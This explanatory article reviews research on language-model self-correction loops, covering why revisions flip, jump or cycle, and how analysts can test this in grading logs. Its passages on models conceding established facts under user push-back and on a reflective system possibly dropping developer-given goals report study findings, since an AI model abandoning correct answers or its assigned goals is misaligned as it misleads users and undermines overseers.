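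In another test, the researchers told each model whether its first answer was right, without revealing the correct option. This external feedback let them test whether a model could fix an error without having to find it first. A model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the other three would correct a third of its mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%. GPT-4o was at chance with 33.4%, while Mistral Large (17.1%) and Llama (16.8%) were well below it.

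The feedback was much better at protecting correct answers. Models kept 97% to 99.9% of the answers they were told were right, and their overall accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with ordinary self-reflection. For the weaker models, much of this gain came from leaving correct answers alone.

More rounds didn't help either. Tao and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 make up to five passes on MalAlgoQA, revising either their own answers or each other's. Nearly all the change came in the first revision, and a temporary gain appeared only when the weaker model saw the stronger one's answer.

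### The argument that reflection adds no information

Tao and colleagues explain these results with a general argument that, without outside information, a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the answer by rereading its own work. Let X be the question, Y the right answer, A₁ the model's first answer and A₂ its revision. The argument has four steps.

1. The model produces A₁ from X, its fixed weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) and some random choices. It has no other access to Y.
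2. It produces A₂ from X, A₁, the same weights and new random choices.
3. Anything that A₁ and A₂ reveal about Y must therefore have come through X. For someone who already knows X and the weights, the two answers contain no further information about Y.
4. That person's uncertainty about Y is the same before and after reading the answers, or H(Y | X, A₁, A₂) = H(Y | X).

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify Y given what is already known. The third step is the data-processing identity, a standard result set out in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021). If Y affects the answers only through X, processing X can't create information about Y.

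The mathematics is correct, but the second answer can still be better than the first. For example, the question "What is 17 × 24?" completely determines its answer, so H(Y | X) is zero before the model writes anything. If the model answers 398 and then corrects it to 408, its accuracy improves even though there was no uncertainty to remove. The entropy measures the uncertainty of a reader who can work out everything the question implies, which a language model often can't do.

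The human annotators received no new evidence in the second pass, yet they improved on all three tasks. A lack of new information is therefore not enough to prevent improvement, so something about how the models revise must also matter.

Nor does the argument predict that revision will make answers worse. Tao and colleagues report "negative information gain" on film ratings, but the quantity in their formula, conditional mutual information, can never be negative. What they actually estimate is the change in how well the answers predict the truth. For multiple choice, this is the change in the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer. For ratings it is:

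½ log₂(first squared error / second squared error)

This gives about −0.18 bits for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and +0.14 bits for the human average. Tao and colleagues say the measure adds no evidence beyond accuracy and squared error. It puts different tasks on one scale, and a negative value just means the answers got worse.

### More computation without more evidence

The main objection to the argument is that real reasoners have limited time and computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical information theory assumes an observer with no such limits. Under that theory, a mathematician who derives a theorem from known axioms gains no information, and neither does a program that becomes a superhuman game player using only the rules. The paper proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computation can learn from data, and by that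 measure computation can create information.

*Information, Processes and Games* (2016) similarly argues that computation increases information only relative to whoever uses the result. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes an earlier measure, predictive V-information, which accounts for the observer's computing limits and can also increase through processing.

These theories show only that a second pass could help. For it to do so, the extra computation has to uncover something useful that the first pass missed. Suppose a triage note lists a drug that slows the heart and can hide the racing pulse of a patient who is losing blood. A model that overlooked the drug at first might notice it on rereading and give a more urgent grade. But rereading can't recover a blood pressure that the nurse never recorded, and it can't help if the model never learned what the drug does. *The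 Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says that self-critique in general can't identify information missing from the model's knowledge.

The experiment by Tao and colleagues left little room for extra computation. Models had to give the rating or option first, then a comment of one or two sentences. Four of the five main models don't reason at length before replying, so they committed to an answer before writing any new explanation. They could use the short explanation from the first pass but had no space to work through the problem again. The results are therefore good evidence about quick reconsideration but weaker evidence about a loop that lets the model redo its reasoning.

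### Gains from revision without outside help

In *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), four small open-weight models each wrote eight solutions to a mathematics problem, then rewrote, criticised and corrected every solution over four rounds. A majority vote among the eight final answers decided the result. The process used no test results or answer key. On a set of 500 problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 29.4% with a vote among eight unrevised solutions and 58.0% with a vote among the revised ones.

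A gain this large is hard to reconcile with the claim that revision without outside information can't work. But it doesn't show that the written critique caused most of the improvement, since the same procedure reached 55.6% without it. The rewriting step could also extend an unfinished solution, so some of the gain may have come from completing answers rather than correcting them.

Revision also used far more computation than the ordinary vote. Each revised solution took 13 model calls, or 104 for all eight, while the ordinary vote took eight calls in total. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't match total computation. With the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, revision gained only 2.6 points over the ordinary vote on the same problems.

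Very short prompts can sometimes trigger useful corrections too. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), adding the word "Wait" to a response raised DeepSeek-V3's score on a self-correction test from 0.567 to 0.902, almost matching a related model trained to reason at length. The word gives no information about the problem, so the model must already have had much of the ability it needed. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found that most corrections in a small model's successful reasoning barely changed its chance of success, though some lowered it and a few raised it a great deal.

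Someone running a loop could instead spend the same effort on fresh attempts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on competition mathematics and programming. Repeated answering often improved accuracy over the rounds, but independent attempts followed by a vote or a selection step did better for the same number of solutions. On mathematics, the prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find problems with its answer.

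Gu and colleagues then looked for the cause. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt didn't lower accuracy, so longer prompts probably weren't the cause. Applying the same vote to the successive answers didn't close the gap. But the successive answers resembled each other more than independent ones did, and the models reasoned for less time when they could see earlier solutions. A second look can therefore explore less than a new draw would.

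*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) found a similar effect in small programming models. After a program failed its tests, the model either tried again from the original prompt or saw the program with a bare notice that it was wrong. With up to eight retries, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.9% of the tasks with fresh attempts and 68.8% when it saw its earlier code. Many more of the retries produced near-identical programs when the model saw that code. At 7 billion parameters, the difference was no longer significant. Failed tests triggered the retries, so this was not intrinsic self-correction, but the comparison isolates the harm of seeing a bad first attempt.

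Some evidence favours revision over fresh attempts. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that, contrary to Gu and colleagues, successive refinement beat parallel attempts on several open-weight models when both used the same amount of computation. In *PAG* (2025), a small model specially trained in self-correction did better by correcting each solution once than by voting among fresh solutions, even though the vote used four times the computation. Because of that training, the result is a poor guide to prompting an ordinary model, but it is another reason not to treat the failures of self-correction as a law of information theory.

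### Drift in moral judgements and preferences

In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeated a moral instruction in every round, such as telling the model to give an unbiased answer that didn't rely on stereotypes. Performance improved and then levelled off. Multiple-choice tasks usually settled after one round, while rewriting toxic text took about six. Most of the text experiments used a single model with 7 billion parameters.

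Liu and colleagues propose that the instruction activates moral concepts inside the model, which makes it less uncertain and its wording less variable. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to recognise toxicity and compared the classifier's direction with the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing text). Both the activity and the model's uncertainty settled over the rounds. Changes in the activity predicted with 83% accuracy whether uncertainty would rise or fall. This is a correlation, and since uncertainty usually fell, a rule that always predicted a fall might also have scored well.

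When Liu and colleagues inserted immoral instructions at rounds 2, 5 and 8, the internal measure immediately moved towards toxicity, despite the moral instructions in earlier rounds. The model stayed settled only while the instruction stayed the same. These results differ from the film ratings partly because a moral instruction specifies which standard to apply, whereas a bare request to reconsider a rating doesn't specify what would make it better.

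In an earlier study, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) asked whether models would keep their preferences after examining them. They worried that a system working on long projects would learn to step back from failing plans, and that if it stepped back far enough, it might reconsider the goals its developers had given it and drop them.

In one experiment, researchers repeatedly asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which of two cards from the strategy game Dominion was more valuable. They looked for cycles, such as preferring card A to B, B to C and C to A, then showed each model its own cycles and asked whether to remove them. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles and always chose to remove them, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept them.

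In another experiment, both models began solving equations by a method that couldn't work. When interrupted and asked, GPT-4 became more likely to favour changing method just before it actually did so. GPT-3.5-turbo didn't show this pattern. Lucassen and colleagues concluded that the more capable model was better at stepping back and more willing to revise unstable preferences. They called the results very preliminary, and two models are hardly enough to establish a trend. Removing a contradiction between card choices is also very different from abandoning a goal.

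Liu and colleagues later measured moral decisions more directly, as did Huang and Zhang, who replayed moral vignettes. Neither study asked models to re-examine their broader goals, so these experiments leave the original worry largely untested.

### Recognising drift in a log

A run of changes in one direction can come from a pull towards a default or from a model that keeps finding relevant details. Looking only at extreme answers is misleading, because a new draw also tends to move them towards the middle. If a model gives a patient a 5 through an unlucky draw, its next grade will probably be lower even without any pull towards a default.

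The spread of grades across all cases is a better guide. Suppose a model grades 100 patients from 1 to 5 and uses each grade 20 times. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.41. If the model grades everyone afresh, many individual grades may change, but the spread should stay about the same. If it instead gives grades 1 to 5 to 5, 25, 40, 25 and 5 patients respectively, the standard deviation falls to 0.95 because the grades have moved closer to 3.

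Revisions that narrow the spread of grades may still be improvements, since the first grades may have been too extreme. The analyst needs some cases with known answers to see whether the error fell. Starting the same case from different first grades, such as 2 in one run and 4 in another, also helps.

| What to check | New draw | Pull towards a default | Learning from the case |
|---|---|---|---|
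| Spread across cases | About the same as in fresh grades | Usually narrower | Closer to the spread of the correct grades |
| Error on cases with known answers | About the same | Depends on how close the default is to the truth | Falls |
| Final grade from different starting grades | Varies as fresh grades do | Similar for most cases | Close to the correct grade for each case |

Agreement between the runs doesn't prove learning, because a strong default would also make them agree. The analyst should therefore include patients who need different grades. If a minor sprain and a suspected heart attack both end at 3, whatever grade they started from, the model is following its default.

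## Why decisions jump when the model is asked to doubt them

In the jump log, the model twice graded a patient as 4 and then switched to 1, the most urgent grade. A pull towards a default might gather grades in the middle of the scale, but it wouldn't normally move a grade from near one end to the other. The request to reconsider may cause such a jump by leading the model to write an objection, which then influences the next grade.

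### How a request for criticism could produce a jump

Suppose the instruction in that round was "Find problems with your grade, then revise it." The jump could then happen in four steps:

1. The instruction implies that the grade has a fault, although nobody has checked it.
2. The model writes a critique that names a fault. It might write that the patient's stomach pain could come from internal bleeding.
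3. The model chooses its next grade with this critique in the prompt. Internal bleeding is an emergency, so a 4 no longer fits the text.
4. The model chooses 1, the grade that fits the critique best. Nothing in the procedure requires a stronger reason for moving three grades than for moving one.

Researchers have measured parts of this sequence in separate experiments, but the links between them are still partly guesswork.

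| Step | What experiments have measured | What remains a hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Different requests change how often models keep their answers | Models treat the request as a sign of a fault |
| Critique | Models usually write an argument for a wrong option when told to | They find fault just as readily when free to approve the answer |
| New answer | Such arguments overturn many correct answers | Critiques written inside a loop have the same effect |
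| Distance | The experiments below don't measure it | Models move to distant options as readily as to near ones |

### The wording of the request

Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked three models a set of questions and then told them to think again, whether or not the first answer was right. The tests included 187 questions about what caused an event and 250 about whether an argument was logically valid, all with two possible answers. On the questions about causes, the models kept their first answers at very different rates under two versions of the request:

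| Model | "Please think again carefully" | Routine double-check, after a question about confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39% | 65% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 13% | 98% |

The second version presented the check as something the researchers always do, which gives a model less reason to suspect a fault in this particular answer. That fits the first step of the sequence. But the models had also just rated their confidence in the answer, which may have made them stick to it. The results in the table aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

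Mistral changed 87% of its answers, which is too many for it to have simply drawn again at random. If a model picks one of two options with probability p, two independent picks differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. The request must therefore have pushed Mistral away from whatever it had chosen. Pawitan and Holmes also kept ordinary randomness very low by setting the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero. Only about 1% of answers then differed between runs.

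Whether an answer changed had little to do with whether it was right. When Mistral changed an answer, the new one was right only 36% of the time on questions about causes and 32% on logic questions. Each question had two options, so about two-thirds of the answers it changed had been correct. The models' first answers were 62% to 70% correct on these tasks, so changing answers at random would have produced much the same result.

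The models' confidence ratings also did not predict very well whether they would change an answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo both rated their confidence at 100% for every answer to the logic questions, yet GPT-4 Turbo often changed its answers when asked to think again. On questions about causes, however, GPT-4o kept 93% of the answers it had rated at 95 or above and 77% of the rest. Requiring the models to plan their reasoning before answering seemed to help more. It made GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral much less likely to change their answers but had little effect on GPT-4o.

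*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that the phrase "find problems" in a prompt biases a model towards changing its answer. The researchers compared prompts containing that phrase with prompts that asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect. With the neutral wording and a temperature of zero, every model improved. The biased wording lowered accuracy for some models on some tasks. On common-sense questions, its effect was large for GPT and Llama models but small for the others.

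These results are about accuracy, so they only indirectly support the idea of a push towards change. The across-the-board gains also seem inconsistent with the poor self-correction results that Kamoi and Tao found. A safer reading is that neutral wording removes one cause of harmful flips, whether or not the second look is useful.

### Writing an argument against a correct answer

The seven models in *Who Flips?* usually argued for a wrong answer when told to. The researchers took 2,052 four-option questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and told each model to argue for each wrong option in 1, 3, 5 or 10 sentences. On average, the models refused 13.2% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 refused 0.1% of the time, and the small Llama-3.1-8B refused 41.3%.

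Knowing the right answer made little difference to how often the models refused. On average, they refused 13.5% of the time on questions they later answered correctly and 11.6% of the time on those they got wrong. The gap was largest for Qwen3.5-4B, which refused 12.3% of the time on the first group and 6.1% on the second.

A reflection loop has a problem if it produces a critique for nearly every answer, because those critiques contain little information about which answers are wrong. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right, and a "find problems" prompt produces an objection to 80% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. Among 100 answers, 64 right ones and 18 wrong ones would receive an objection, so an answer with an objection would still have a 78% chance (64 in 82) of being right. The objection should therefore lower confidence by only two percentage points.

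The content of the critique could still justify a larger change. If the critique cites a low blood pressure recorded in the nurse's note, the model can check the note. But an objection that the symptoms "could be more serious" would fit almost any patient, so it gives the model little reason to change its decision.

The models in *Who Flips?* were also told to defend a particular wrong option, whereas a model in a loop can usually approve its own answer, as ChatGPT nearly always did in the *Self-Refine* mathematics test. How often a model's critique includes a made-up fault therefore depends on the task and the prompt. Anyone running a loop can measure this rate by collecting critiques of answers known to be correct.

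### Changing the answer after reading the argument

In a fresh session, each model answered the question normally. If the answer was right, the researchers showed the model an argument for a wrong option and asked again. They introduced the argument by simply stating that it supported another choice, and no user expressed disagreement. In a second version, they also told the model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session.

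| Model | Flips, anonymous argument | Flips, argument labelled as its own | Anonymous, 1 sentence | Anonymous, 10 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | 76.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | 61.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | 36.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | 25.1% | 21.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | 23.4% | 20.7% |
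| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | 19.1% | 15.7% |

The second and third columns average over all four lengths and use identical arguments, so the 18.7-point rise for Qwen3.5-4B came entirely from the sentence naming the model as the author. The labelled version is closer to a self-reflection loop, which usually presents the critique as the model's own work.

The argument's length mattered less. Only the two smaller Qwen models flipped clearly more often after ten sentences than after one. The three steadiest models flipped slightly less often after the longer arguments, but within the margin of error. Asking for shorter critiques therefore wouldn't reliably reduce flips in a reflection loop.

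Replacing a model's own arguments with those of other models also made little difference on average, with flip rates of 50.2% and 48.6% for ten-sentence arguments. Which model was challenged explained 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, while which model wrote the argument explained 12.0%. In a loop where one model criticises and another revises, the choice of reviser therefore probably matters more than the choice of critic.

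A particularly good argument can still make some models change their answers more often. When the researchers used the argument that had flipped the most models on each question, the flip rate for Qwen3.5-9B rose from 45.8% to 69.4%, while GPT-5.1's barely changed. These results may overstate the effect on new models, because the researchers selected the arguments using the same models. But each extra round of reflection gives a model another critique, so a model that keeps its answer through several weak objections might change it after a later one.

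Flips were most common where answers are hard to verify. The average flip rate was 20.9% in elementary mathematics, 69.2% in virology and 80.8% in moral disputes. Models also tended to flip when their first answers were longer and more hedged. These patterns don't establish a cause, but they suggest that a reflection loop for triage or essay marking needs its own stability test, even if the model is steady on mathematics.

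The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have made the models easier to sway. They also included no neutral follow-up, so it isn't clear how many answers would have changed without an argument. Repetition alone can't explain Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate, though, since even random picks among four options would change the answer only 75% of the time. The flip rate counts any wrong final answer, including one that the argument didn't support. The researchers challenged only correct answers, so it isn't clear from a high flip rate whether the same model would accept a good correction.

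### The pull of the earlier answer

Seeing its own earlier answer can make a model less likely to change it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested this by asking models to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then showed or hid the model's first answer and gave it advice from a fictional second model, along with how often that adviser was supposedly right. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank.

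Google's small model Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. With the first answer visible, it never changed its answer after blank or supportive advice, even though the prompt allowed it to, so all the changes came after opposing advice. If the average weights the three kinds of advice equally, the model changed its answer in about 39% of the cases with opposing advice.

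Asking a model to reconsider is not always enough to change its answer. Gemma switched only when given a specific alternative, while Mistral changed most of its answers after being told only to "think again". The tasks and prompts differed as well as the models, so it is risky to assume that either pattern is typical.

Opposing advice should sometimes change an answer, and Bayes' rule gives the right amount. Suppose a model is 80% sure of option B, and an independent adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses A. The new probability of B is:

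(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

The model should keep its answer but lower its confidence from 80% to 63%. If the adviser had chosen B, confidence should have risen to 90%. The fall of 17 points is larger than the rise of 10, so reacting more strongly to opposition is not by itself a mistake. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared the models with this rule, and report that the models gave opposing advice too much weight relative to supportive advice.

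A critique written by the same model deserves less weight than this imaginary adviser's advice, because it isn't independent of the first answer. Both can rest on the same misunderstanding of the patient's note.

Models also change their answers when the objection comes from a user. University of Arizona News' *Study* describes a 2026 experiment that exposed seven older models to repeated false statements. Some alternately accepted and rejected the same statement, which the researchers call reverberation. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a test of 15 models on established climate facts. According to Down To Earth's *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, sustained disagreement lowered accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points, and every model conceded at least once. About 80% of the concessions came at the first objection, before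 the user claimed expertise or invented evidence.

### How far the answer moves

These experiments support the claim that an objection can change an answer, but a jump also requires the new answer to be far away. An invented calculation illustrates how that could happen. Each factor represents how strongly the critique about internal bleeding favours a grade:

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
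|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the critique | 2% | 8% | 25% | 50% | 15% |
| Factor from the critique | 60 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probability after the critique | 39% | 26% | 16% | 16% | 2% |
| The same, with a penalty for distance | 5% | 11% | 20% | 61% | 3% |

The third row shows each starting probability multiplied by its factor and divided by the sum of these products. The most likely grade moves straight from 4 to 1. In the last row, each result is also divided by 3 for every grade of distance from 4, so the result for grade 1 is divided by 27 and grade 4 remains the most likely.

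An ordinary loop has no such penalty. The model may have learned that neighbouring grades have similar meanings, which could keep some moves small, but the procedure doesn't require small moves. A penalty would also stop the model from making an urgent correction if the patient really were bleeding.

None of the experiments above can settle whether distant options win too easily. Pawitan and Holmes used two-option questions for their main tests, so every flip was the same size. *Who Flips?* counted changes among four options without measuring how far apart they were. The latitude questions had numerical distances, but Kumaran and colleagues put the wrong option 50% away from the truth for Gemma and only 6.25% away for GPT-4o and o1-preview, to make the task similarly difficult for each. Any effect of distance therefore can't be separated from differences between the models. The squared errors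 that Tao and colleagues reported for film ratings don't show how far each rating moved either.

On this evidence, the link between self-criticism and large jumps is still a hypothesis. The published records from *Who Flips?* might allow a partial test, because some mathematics questions have numerical answer options. Researchers could check whether arguments for a number close to the right answer cause more flips than arguments for a distant one.

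A proper test would use an ordered scale with at least five options and record the old answer, the critique, the option the critique supports and the new answer in every round. It would also need some cases with known correct answers, and starting answers spread across the scale, because an answer that starts at 3 out of 5 can move at most two places.

When categories are arranged as a tree, the distance between two of them can be the number of levels up to their first shared heading. In a system that sorts customer complaints, "late refund" and "refused refund" might share a heading one level up, "refunds", while "late refund" and "forgotten password" might share only the top one. Changing a decision from "late refund" to "forgotten password" would send the complaint to a different department, while changing it to "refused refund" might not affect who handles it.

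The test should also vary the critique, for example by arguing for a near option in one run and a distant option in another. Distant options are often less plausible, so researchers should pick two options that the model chooses about equally often in fresh attempts. If the model then accepts both arguments equally often, distance isn't restraining it.

### Telling a jump from sampling noise

A grade can change a lot even when reflection has no effect. Suppose a patient has chest pain that could be a heart attack or a pulled muscle, and the model gives a 1 in half its fresh attempts and a 4 in the other half. Two fresh grades will then be three places apart half the time. For another patient, whose fresh grades are always 3 or 4, a three-place change would be unusual. The resampling baseline therefore has to record the distance between fresh grades for each case.

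Setting the temperature to zero reduces this noise but doesn't remove it; 1% of answers still differed in Pawitan and Holmes's experiment. Kumaran and colleagues used a closer control than asking the question afresh. They kept the two-turn conversation but replaced both the model's first answer and the advice with "xx". Any change in that condition came from random sampling or small differences in the prompt.

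A small set of fresh attempts can miss a fairly common answer, so a single jump to a grade that never appeared in those attempts is suspicious but not conclusive. In a log of hundreds of patients, a few such jumps are likely to happen by chance.

Replaying the round gives a clearer result. The analyst saves the conversation up to the point where the model has written its critique, then runs the revision 20 times. The analyst then removes the critique and asks for the final grade another 20 times. If the model gives a 1 in 12 of the first 20 runs and in none of the second 20, chance alone would produce a split that uneven in fewer than one in 10,000 such comparisons.

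The critique varies between runs, so the analyst should also generate, say, ten new critiques of the same grade and run several revisions after each. If the revised grades agree after the same critique but differ between critiques, the jump depends on which objection the model happens to write. If they vary as much after the same critique as they do between critiques, the revision step causes the instability, and a better critique prompt is unlikely to fix it.

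## Why revisions return to answers already given

An objection can make a model abandon its answer, but in the repeat log the model kept returning to old grades, although it was asked for a new one each round. This alternation is easy to spot, while other repeats are harder to find because the flip measures don't detect them.

| Pattern | Invented example | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer again | The prompt rules out 3, and the model gives 3 | The instruction for that round, since the log contains no flip |
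| Same kind of error in a new answer | The model changes a 4 to a 5 and then to a 3, each time overlooking a drug that hides a racing pulse | The written reasons |
| Alternation between two answers | 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 | The share of returns |

A model that ignores every instruction to change its answer has a flip rate of zero, so it looks perfectly stable. If a model instead keeps giving new answers that repeat the same error, it looks unstable, even though its share of returns may be zero.

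### The same fault in a new answer

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) looked for repeated faults in an open-ended task. Eight models had to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of trick questions. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each new question had to be clear and fairly simple, with a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it couldn't copy or lightly reword a published test question.

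The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and all of them have successors. Each model produced four questions in each of eight sessions. In half the sessions it had to invent the questions, and in the other half it had to find existing trick questions from outside the test. Three models graded every question, and a question failed if any of them rejected it.

The model then explained why its rejected questions had failed and wrote advice for its next attempt. It retried each question four times: with keywords, an explanation, step-by-step instructions, and no advice.

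| Task | Passed at first | Passed after reflection | Share of rejected questions repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent questions | 17.2% | 28.1% | 13% |
| Find questions | 28.9% | 60.2% | 44% |
| Both | 23.0% | 44.1% | 27% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For both tasks together, 77% of questions failed at first, and the gain of 21.1 points is 27% of that share.

The models retried only rejected questions, so the pass rate couldn't fall, and the test was easier than intrinsic self-correction. If each retry had been as likely to pass as a first attempt, 23% of the rejected questions would have passed, close to the 27% that did. Reflection did worse than this baseline when the models invented questions and better when they searched for them. The baseline is slightly too high, because weaker models and harder prompts produced more of the rejected questions.

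The written advice added little. Retrying with no advice did about as well as retrying with keywords or instructions. Explanations did best, but only by about one more question answered correctly.

Of the 567 retries that failed again, 484 (85.4%) had the same kind of fault as the original question. To see how often this would happen by chance, Weatherhead and colleagues shuffled the fault categories among retries that shared the same task and type of advice. The shuffled faults still matched 74.7% of the time, because a few faults accounted for most failures. The excess over chance was 10.7 points, a much smaller effect than the 85.4% figure alone suggests.

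Even that excess may not come from reflection. The shuffle mixed the results of all eight models. If one model tends to copy known riddles and another to write sums that are too hard, each will repeat its own fault even in fresh sessions. A better baseline would be the faults the same model makes when it restarts from the same prompt. The labels are also imperfect, since human coders and the grading models agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

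In one clear case of repetition, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a riddle about the growth of lily pads, which is one of the test's original questions. It wrote that the riddle was widely shared and not part of the test. After reflecting on the rejection, it submitted the same riddle with the same justification.

Models built to reason at length had no advantage. In the paper's formal comparison, the pass rate rose by 3.6 points for the five reasoning models and 11.1 points for the other three. These figures don't match the paper's results for each model, which average to a gain of about 21.6 points in both groups. Because of this mismatch, it is unclear whether the reasoning models did worse.

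### Commitment to a visible answer

A model may return to an earlier answer because the prompt presents it as the model's own. Kumaran and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer much less often when the prompt included that answer, and they ran further experiments to find out why.

They first tested whether Gemma was just copying its earlier answer. They asked which of two numbers was even, a question Gemma always answered correctly, and then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted errors but only 8.8% of its own answers, so it must have used the question again. It still kept about a quarter of the errors on a trivial question, although the prompt sometimes included advice that may have supported the wrong answer.

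Text in the prompt might also outweigh what a model learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so Gemma needed no stored knowledge. Gemma still changed fewer answers when it could see them (17.2%) than when it couldn't (33.2%).

The effect disappeared when the prompt credited the visible answer to another model. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Tao and colleagues attributed the earlier answer to "another annotator" in their second pass, so their experiment may have removed much of this commitment. In *Who Flips?*, labelling an argument against the answer as the model's own made the argument more persuasive and the answer less stable. Both there and in the Gemma experiment, models gave more weight to text labelled as their own.

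Gemma also overreacted strongly to contrary advice. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supportive advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no useful information, yet when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer in about half of cases, even when it had been 77% confident.

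Commitment and overreaction together could make a model alternate between two answers. Suppose it first rates a patient's urgency as 3, then overreacts to a critique in favor of greater urgency by switching to 2. The next critique contains an objection to 2. The prompt still contains the earlier 3 and the model's reasons for it, but no case for 1, 4 or 5, so returning to 3 is the easiest way to answer the new objection.

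This explanation is a hypothesis. The experiments had only two turns, and most offered only two options, so they couldn't show a model leaving an answer and later returning to it. An analyst can test the hypothesis by replaying a round with the earlier grades hidden, and again with the same grades credited to someone else. If returns to earlier answers become rarer in both versions, the cause is probably the model's tendency to favor its own answers.

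### An answer named in order to forbid it

The instruction "Do not answer 3 again" puts a 3 in the prompt. Models often reuse text from their prompt, as the small programming models did in Verma's experiment, so telling a model not to give a specific answer might make it more likely to give that answer.

The evidence for this is indirect and mixed. In Weatherhead and colleagues' experiment, models kept submitting published test questions despite an explicit ban, although they could list those questions when asked. The researchers also tested prompts with and without examples, partly to see whether supplying prohibited questions mattered. Examples improved the results by 4.3 points, which doesn't fit the idea that showing a model forbidden material generally makes the model copy it.

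Neither study compared the same round with and without an instruction not to repeat an answer. Someone running a loop can do this by replaying a saved round with three instructions:

1. "Review the grade."
2. "Give a grade other than 3."
3. "Give a grade you have not given yet."

If a ban works, the model should give a grade of 3 less often with the second and third instructions than with the first. If naming the grade encourages copying, 3 should be more common with the second instruction than with the third. Twenty replays of each instruction would be enough to detect only large differences, since even five 3s with one instruction and none with another would be borderline evidence.

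### Checks that only confirm

Sometimes a model keeps an answer after a check that was unlikely to change it. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies passages in which a model reaches a correct step, writes something like "Wait, let me double-check", and then confirms that step.

The researchers used a larger model to find these passages in solutions to 500 mathematics problems. Its labels matched human ones 80.6% of the time. The small reasoning model that wrote the solutions tended to give a lower probability to an opening word such as "Wait" when it began a confirming check than when it began another kind of reflection. When the researchers restarted the small model from the same point, it sometimes continued the solution instead of checking.

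The researchers then blocked the word "Wait" whenever its probability was low. Responses from five reasoning models became 8.4% to 18.7% shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. The blocked checks had therefore contributed little, partly because most confirming checks follow steps that are already correct. In some responses, each check made another more likely, and the model got stuck in a loop of confirmations. The researchers excluded these repetitive endings from their main counts.

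This evidence comes from single responses, so it doesn't show how often a separate round of critique merely confirms an answer, though the same problem can occur there. An analyst can measure it by planting wrong grades in cases with known answers and counting how many the model approves.

### Fixed points and two-step cycles

A model can also return to an earlier answer without any commitment to it. Suppose a loop carries forward only the latest answer, and the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Each round then applies a fixed rule, F, that turns one answer into the next. An answer that F leaves unchanged, so that F(x) = x, is called a fixed point. Two different answers that lead to each other, so that F(x) = y and F(y) = x, form a two-step cycle.

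On a five-point scale, this kind of loop must return to an earlier grade within five revisions, because the first answer and five revisions produce six grades and the scale has only five. After that, the loop repeats the same sequence forever. For example, if the rule turns 3 into 2 and 2 into 3, the grades starting from 3 are 3, 2, 3, 2, 3.

A loop that includes its whole history in each prompt, like the one in the repeat log, doesn't have to behave this way, because the model never receives the same prompt twice.

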